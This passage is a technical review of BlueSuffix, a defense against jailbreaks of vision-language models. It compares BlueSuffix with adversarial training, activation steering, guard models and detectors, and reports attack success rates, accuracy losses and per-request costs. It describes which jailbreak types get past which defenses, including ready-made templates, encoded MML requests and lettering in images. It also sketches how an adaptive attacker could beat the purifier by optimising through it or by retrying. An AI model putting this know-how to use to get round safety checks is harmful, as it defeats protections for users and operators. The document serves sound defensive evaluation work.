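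Zhao and colleagues also claim transfer because a generator trained with LLaVA's answers protects other models. Transfer among the open models is a fairly easy test, since all three use the language model Vicuna. Gemini is a harder test, but there the purifiers leave little room for the generator to improve the results.

Against the attacks that change only the image or only the text, BlueSuffix reached an ASR of 0% on every model. These tests were small. The Visual Adversarial Attack used 40 prompts, and the other three used 100 each from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. When none of n attacks succeeds, the highest true success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

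$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 7.2% for 40 prompts and 3.0% for 100. The improvement on LLaVA is still beyond doubt, since AutoDAN succeeded on 80 of 100 prompts without a defense. Comparisons with the better competing defenses are less certain. Continuous Adversarial Training, a white-box defense, allowed 2 successes out of 40 and BlueSuffix allowed none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Gemini, the Visual Adversarial Attack with images made on LLaVA succeeded only once in 40 attempts without a defense.

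The zeros also seem to be partly due to the choice of questions. If the defended LLaVA gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests as often as it did to plain requests from RedTeam-2K, 8% of the time, a run of 100 requests would produce no harmful answers only about once in 4,000 tries. The AdvBench requests are presumably more blatant, which makes them easier for the text purifier to flag and for the target model to refuse.

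### Harmless requests

Zhao and colleagues tested how BlueSuffix affects ordinary users by pairing each of 500 AlpacaEval text prompts with a harmless image and sending them to LLaVA. GPT-4o judged whether each answer properly addressed the prompt. The benign passing rate was 81.6% without a defense and 78.0% with BlueSuffix. DiffPure alone scored 78.8%, the fixed prompt 74.8%, and the two together 74.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 18.4% of answers that failed without a defense to the difficulty of grading, but LLaVA may have answered some of those prompts wrongly.

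The 3.6-point loss amounts to 18 answers. If the two rates came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 8.6. Both rates presumably come from the same 500 prompts, so the precision depends on how many individual verdicts changed, which the paper does not report. If 29 answers went from pass to fail and 11 from fail to pass, the loss would be statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.1 points. If those counts were 69 and 51, the net loss would still be 18 answers but could be due to chance. The 16-answer lead over the fixed prompt is about as uncertain.

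So the average loss on such prompts is probably small and unlikely to exceed about 9 points. But the test covers a narrow range of use. AlpacaEval prompts are written to make sense without a picture, so the test can hardly detect whether purification damages image details that a user needs. Most of the prompts are also so neutral that the text purifier should return them unchanged, which makes them a weak test for false alarms. Zhao and colleagues do not separately test legitimate questions on sensitive subjects or report a benign passing rate for the other three models.

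### An attacker who knows the defense

For the adaptive test, Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every component, including the trained generator. The attacker runs a harmful request through BlueSuffix, applies BAP to the purified image and text, and submits the result. BlueSuffix then cleans it again before LLaVA answers. The average ASR on MM-SafetyBench rose from 4.65% to 5.64%, or from 75 questions to 90. The rate rose from 6.19% to 9.28% for illegal activity and from 3.08% to 7.69% for legal advice, but fell slightly for hate speech. The overall increase of 15 questions could be due to chance.

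Zhao and colleagues conclude that the defense is highly robust to this attack. It is, but the attack makes poor use of what the attacker knows. BAP still looks for an image and a text that work when they reach the target directly, and the purified input is only its starting point. The search takes no account of the second cleaning, which can destroy the new perturbation just as the first destroyed the old one. A fully adaptive attacker would look for an image v′ and a text t′ that still produce a harmful answer y* after cleaning by the whole defense D:

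$$\max_{v',\,t'} \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log p(y^{*} \mid D(v', t'))\big]$$

The expectation averages over the random choices in the defense, mainly the noise in the image purifier and the wording of the suffix. This search is harder because it has to pass through a diffusion model and two language models, and words can't be changed in small steps as pixels can. But attacks that accounted for the purifier sharply reduced DiffPure's measured accuracy with image classifiers, which is a reason to expect an ASR higher than 5.64%. Defenses for language models have also done worse against stronger attacks. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) reports a 25% success rate against the Circuit Breaker defense, compared with 2.5% for GCG.

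An attacker could also try again. Zhao and colleagues report one result per question, but the purifier draws fresh noise each time, so the same input may fail once and succeed later. If every attempt had an independent 4.65% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the successes are likely to cluster on certain questions. Measuring it would only require repeating the existing test.

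## Choosing between BlueSuffix and other defenses

In March 2025 the developers of a competing defense, E²AT (originally ProEAT), published a test of BlueSuffix on JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues. Its attacks differ from those Zhao and colleagues had tried. The table gives the ASR on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard, the third defense in the table, fine-tunes a VLM on examples of safe and unsafe images and requests.

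| Type of attack | No defense | BlueSuffix | VLGuard | E²AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: logical rewording | 64% | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| Text: persuasive rewording | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Text: ready-made template | 69% | 65% | 50% | 8% |
| Image: lettering (FigStep) | 36% | 6% | 0% | 18% |
| Image: picture related to the question | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 20.2% | 11.2% | 5.4% |

BlueSuffix more than halves the mean attack success rate (ASR). It does well against FigStep, which writes the harmful request in the image. The image purifier leaves large lettering in place, so most of this protection presumably comes from the text purifier and the suffix. But templates, which are ready-made scripts wrapped around a request, succeed almost as often as without a defense and account for nearly two-thirds of the remaining ASR. Two other open VLMs show the same pattern. Mean ASR fell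 from 26.6% to 13.2% on Bunny and from 43.4% to 22.6% on mPLUG-Owl2, but templates still succeeded 41% of the time on Bunny and 65% on mPLUG-Owl2.

The E²AT paper attributes BlueSuffix's weakness against templates to its reliance on purifiers, since protection drops sharply when the text purifier fails to produce a suitable rewrite. This is plausible because a purifier that detects no risk in a template passes it on unchanged, leaving only a short suffix to counter a long script. Templates are hard for other defenses too. VLGuard let half of them through, and two other defenses in the test, a trained text prefix and a hardened image encoder, let through 64%.

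BlueSuffix also made the models less useful. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, accuracy fell by about 5 points for each of three models: from 54.5% to 49.1% for LLaVA, from 55.4% to 50.4% for Bunny and from 65.0% to 59.9% for mPLUG-Owl2. This loss is somewhat larger than the 3.6 points Zhao and colleagues measured with AlpacaEval prompts, and it is more relevant to users who need the model to interpret images.

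These figures come from the E²AT developers, whose defense competes with BlueSuffix. To save computation, they used the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct as BlueSuffix's text purifier. Llama did about as well as GPT-4o in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but those tests used BAP, and a small model may handle long templates less well. The E²AT developers also used different judges, which were based on LLaVA. Still, their setup does not seem to have put BlueSuffix at much of a disadvantage. On MM-SafetyBench, BlueSuffix cut LLaVA's ASR from 29% to 4%, close to the result in the original paper, although the E²AT tests used the benchmark's own pictures instead of BAP. On health advice the rate rose from 0% to 10%, so the problem Zhao and colleagues saw with financial advice may extend to other professional topics.

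### Why the ranking depends on the attacks

VLGuard beats BlueSuffix on every row of the table above but loses to it in the paper by Zhao and colleagues. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) helps explain why. It found that VLGuard protected LLaVA against FigStep but failed against GCG and the image Jailbreaking Prompt. Attackers compute both from the model's parameters, and Zhao and colleagues tested with both. VLGuard trains a model to refuse harmful content that it can read or see, which does not help much when an optimized pattern disrupts the refusal itself. BlueSuffix destroys many such patterns before they reach the model but has more trouble with fluent text.

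A small share of optimized attacks can be enough to reverse the ranking. Take the measured means of 11.2% for VLGuard and 20.2% for BlueSuffix on readable attacks, and suppose, for illustration, that optimized attacks succeed 60% of the time against VLGuard and 5% against BlueSuffix. If q is the share of optimized attacks in the test, the two defenses tie when

$$11.2\,(1-q) + 60\,q = 20.2\,(1-q) + 5\,q$$

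which gives q ≈ 0.14. With more than about one optimized attack in seven, BlueSuffix wins. Someone choosing a defense therefore needs a guess about which attacks to expect. Optimized images take expertise and a model with public parameters, whereas anyone can copy a template from a website.

### Safety prompts, detectors and guard models

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 black-box defenses on GPT-4o against the same set of attacks. It includes neither BlueSuffix nor the BAP attack, but it does show how BlueSuffix's nearest alternatives fail.

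AdaShield adds a safety prompt to the request. JailGuard makes altered copies of an input and flags the input if the model's answers to the copies diverge. CIDER removes noise from the image and checks whether this changes how similar the image is in meaning to the text. GuardReasoner-VL is a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request is safe. MLLM-Protector checks the finished answer and rewrites it if it is harmful.

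| Attack | No defense | AdaShield | JailGuard | CIDER | GuardReasoner-VL | MLLM-Protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ (distracting collage) | 23.00% | 9.07% | 3.13% | 3.20% | 19.07% | 14.87% |
| FigStep (lettering) | 9.67% | 1.27% | 9.13% | 9.20% | 8.47% | 4.60% |
| HIMRD (intent split between image and text) | 12.87% | 1.40% | 10.07% | 10.13% | 3.00% | 3.73% |
| MML (encoded request) | 56.60% | 37.93% | 56.13% | 55.47% | 55.60% | 0.27% |

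These rates use a stricter standard than most, because Jia and colleagues count an answer only if it is harmful, does what the user asked and gives a fair amount of detail.

JailGuard and CIDER look for attacks that stop working after small changes to the input, so they catch the collages but miss most of the lettering, which keeps its meaning after such changes. The safety prompt handles both lettering and split requests well. All four defenses that work on the input do badly against MML, which disguises the request and leaves the model to decode it. MLLM-Protector, which checks the model's answer, stops MML almost completely, presumably because the answer is in plain language. But ShieldLM, which also checks answers, left MML's success rate at 56.27%.

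BlueSuffix would probably be weak against MML too, because its text purifier doesn't process the image. An output checker would cover part of that gap, and an operator could run one alongside BlueSuffix.

The GPT-4o comparison includes only attacks, so a defense can score well by blocking too much. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same types of defense on harmless inputs with LLaVA-1.5. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 65.4% with UniGuard's safety prompts and to 74.8% with the guard model Llama Guard 4. CIDER reduced accuracy most on VizWiz, which contains low-quality photographs, from 56.2% to 35.2%. CIDER and BlueSuffix's image purifier both rely on diffusion, so operators whose users send blurry phone pictures should test BlueSuffix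 for the same problem.

### CoDefend: purification with a learned prompt

*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) has the design closest to BlueSuffix. It also purifies the image and uses a language model to add text to the request, but it trains both parts differently.

The purifier is a version of InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images following written instructions, fine-tuned on pairs of attacked and clean images. The instruction used in training was to remove the adversarial noise and keep the details. Unlike DiffPure, it therefore learns what attack patterns look like.

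The text part of CoDefend is a prefix written by a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. To get training examples, the team searched for prefixes that made the correct answer more probable when paired with purified images. The search used gradients from two open models, BLIP and BLIP-2, so the protected model can remain a black box. Llama 2 then learned to imitate the prefixes that led to correct answers, whereas BlueSuffix trains its generator with a reward for safe answers.

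The tests reflect that aim by measuring how well models describe attacked images and answer questions about them. An attack counts as successful if the model gives the attacker's chosen description. CoDefend reduced attack success to 0%, but so did plain DiffPure. The two defenses differed in the quality of the models' answers. When BLIP-2 faced an attack called BARD, it answered 31.25% of questions correctly without a defense, 46.88% with DiffPure, 62.50% with the new purifier and 65.63% with both the new purifier and the prefix. These percentages correspond to 10, 15, 20 and 21 correct answers out of 32, so the prefix seems to have added one correct answer.

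The prefix could reduce accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The team trained a version on BARD alone and tested it on BLIP against another attack, VLATTACK. The purifier raised accuracy from 50.42% with no defense to 58.82%, but adding the prefix brought it back to 50.42%. DiffPure lowered accuracy to 44.54%.

On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 95.13 without a defense, 91.12 with CoDefend and 79.48 after DiffPure on a scale that measures how well a caption matches the content. These figures support Zhu and colleagues' criticism that BlueSuffix inherits DiffPure's poor image quality, though the researchers did not test BlueSuffix itself. Replacing BlueSuffix's image purifier with a fine-tuned one looks promising, but the new combination would need its own jailbreak test because the CoDefend experiments did not measure harmful answers.

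### Changing the model from inside

Owners of a model can train it to resist attacks. VLGuard does this with ordinary safety examples. E²AT uses adversarial training. It generates attacks on the model and trains it to refuse them, while continuing to train on normal conversations. To balance safety and usefulness, it keeps a running average of the error on each kind of data and gives more weight to whichever is larger. LLaVA's accuracy on LLaVA-Bench rose from 54.5% to 57.7%, though mPLUG-Owl2 lost 3.5 points. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* proposes SafeMLLM, which likewise alternates between generating adversarial noise and training the model against it.

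Training a model to resist attacks leaves it weak against those that its training examples barely cover. E²AT trains on faint image noise and meaningless strings of text, and it let through 18% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA, three times as many as BlueSuffix. In tests on LLaVA-1.5 by Jia and colleagues, VLGuard stopped every FigStep attack and cut HIMRD's success rate from about 20% to 1.20%, but MML's rose slightly from a base below 1%.

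A lighter option is to leave the parameters alone and correct the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a request. Activation steering adds a fixed vector r to the activation h at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

Here r is the difference between the model's average activation when it refuses and when it complies, and λ sets the strength of the shift along r. Every request gets the same shift, so users with harmless requests see more refusals.

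Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, make the push depend on the request. Their method, NullSteer, first collects activations from harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix H_b. It then finds the directions in which those activations hardly vary from zero, and builds a matrix P that keeps only these directions. This gives PH_b ≈ 0. The steering step becomes

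$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta P h$$

where the matrix Δ̃ comes from a least-squares fit that turns what is left of harmful activations into a push toward refusal.

In a hypothetical two-dimensional example, the activations of the sampled harmless requests all lie along the first axis, at points such as (2, 0) and (3, 0), so P deletes the first coordinate. A harmful request at (2, 1.5) is left with 1.5 and gets a strong push, while a harmless one at (2.5, 0) is left with nothing and doesn't move. A harmless request on a subject missing from the sample might lie at (2, 0.3), and it would get a fifth of the push that the harmful one gets. The guarantee covers only harmless requests that resemble the sample, so the choice of sample matters for nurses, novelists and other people with unusual but legitimate questions.

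One term in NullSteer's fit is supposed to suppress directions associated with jailbreaks, but as printed it pulls the correction toward them. A working program presumably reverses the sign, so anyone rebuilding NullSteer should check this term.

The tests used image perturbations of several strengths. Against the strongest on MiniGPT-4, NullSteer had an ASR of 7.32%, compared with 9.09% for ASTRA, an earlier steering method, and 37.27% for ECSO, a black-box defense that converts suspicious images into text. At a medium strength, NullSteer and ASTRA had ASRs of 8.75% and 10.91% on LLaVA-1.5, and 4.55% and 5.00% on Qwen2-VL. Most of the gain over ECSO thus comes from steering itself, and the projection adds a little. BlueSuffix's purifier also works best on perturbed images, so these results do not show that an operator with access to activations would be better off with NullSteer.

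Other methods adjust different internals. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* introduces one that changes how much weight the model gives to each image token in its memory of the input. FlowGuard, by Yeon and colleagues, gets by with less access. It queries the model with the text alone, the image alone and both together, and compares the probabilities for the first word of the answer. One of its four signals is

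$$S = \frac{H_{\text{text}} + H_{\text{image}}}{2} - H_{\text{both}}$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is. With harmless inputs, image and text together usually make the model more certain, and S averaged 0.42. Under one attack designed to evade the detector, it fell to −0.31. FlowGuard cut the ASR of FigStep on LLaVA-1.5 from 84.0% to 7.2%, and it also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, where OpenAI reveals only the most likely words. It is weaker against text attacks, of which up to 14.2% succeeded.

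### What each request costs

BlueSuffix adds a diffusion pass, a language-model call and a GPT-2 call to every request. Zhao and colleagues report no timings for these steps. The diffusion pass is probably the slowest. At the noise level Nie and colleagues chose for ImageNet, it would need about 150 runs of the denoising network per image, assuming the usual 1,000-step diffusion process. GPT-2 is so small that it adds little to the total time.

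The text purifier doesn't need the image, so the two purifiers can run at the same time. The total time is then

$$t = \max(t_{\text{image}},\; t_{\text{text}} + t_{\text{suffix}}) + t_{\text{target}}$$

For example, if purifying the image takes 4 seconds, rewriting the text prompt takes 1.5 and generating the suffix takes 0.1, BlueSuffix delays the answer by 4 seconds, instead of the 5.6 needed to run the steps in sequence. The amount of computation is the same either way.

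Measurements of similar defenses suggest that a delay of several seconds is realistic for BlueSuffix. Yeon and colleagues timed five of them on the same hardware, excluding the target model's response time. The delay per request was 1.1 seconds for UniGuard, 1.3 for FlowGuard, 2.3 for Llama Guard 4, 4.5 for MirrorCheck and 8.5 for CIDER. The two slowest generate or denoise images. CIDER's figure is only a rough guide to BlueSuffix, because BlueSuffix may use a different number of denoising steps.

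Defenses inside the model need much less compute to run. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once but adds none per request. For a 13-billion-parameter model with activations of 5,120 numbers, NullSteer's correction is one matrix multiplication per token, about 26 million operations, or 0.2% of the model's own computation. JailGuard is at the other extreme, because the target model has to answer several copies of each request.

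### Evidence on newer models

The newest models tested by Zhao and colleagues and by the E²AT developers, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Bunny, date from 2024. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defenses on five video models, but they cited BlueSuffix without testing it. DiffPure, which they did test, rarely helped. Their attacks hide harmful footage from a model that is supposed to report it, so the results are weak evidence about jailbreaks. However, when the harmful footage was present in every frame, DiffPure made it 18% less distinguishable to an image encoder, which shows that a purifier can obscure the evidence a model needs to recognize danger.

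Without a direct test, the best clue is which attacks still work on newer models. Jia and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded on 4.20% of attempts against GPT-5, while MML succeeded on 15.27% against GPT-5 and 50.67% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither attack relies on a faint pattern that DiffPure could remove. If this is typical of attacks that work on newer models, the image purifier contributes less on those models than it did on LLaVA, and BlueSuffix's success depends on how well the text purifier and the suffix handle disguised requests.

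### Which defense suits whom

A developer who controls the model's parameters and has the resources to retrain it has good reason to start with adversarial training. It gave the lowest mean ASR in the E²AT comparison and adds no delay, and the developer can add examples of lettering and templates to the training data to close the gaps described above. Steering suits an operator who runs an open model but lacks the resources to retrain it, provided the sample of harmless requests is broad enough.

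For customers of a hosted model, a safety prompt and a check on the answers are sensible first steps, since both are easy to add and together they covered most of the attacks on GPT-4o. FlowGuard is worth trying if the provider reveals word probabilities. BlueSuffix makes most sense when the hosted model is weak at refusing, strangers can upload any image, and users will tolerate a few seconds' delay. It also suits services that don't want to block requests outright. On a model that already refuses well, the earlier Gemini results suggest that a fixed prompt does nearly as much with far less overhead. A service that reads receipts, screenshots or poor photographs should avoid DiffPure in its current form, or at least measure the loss of accuracy on its own images first.
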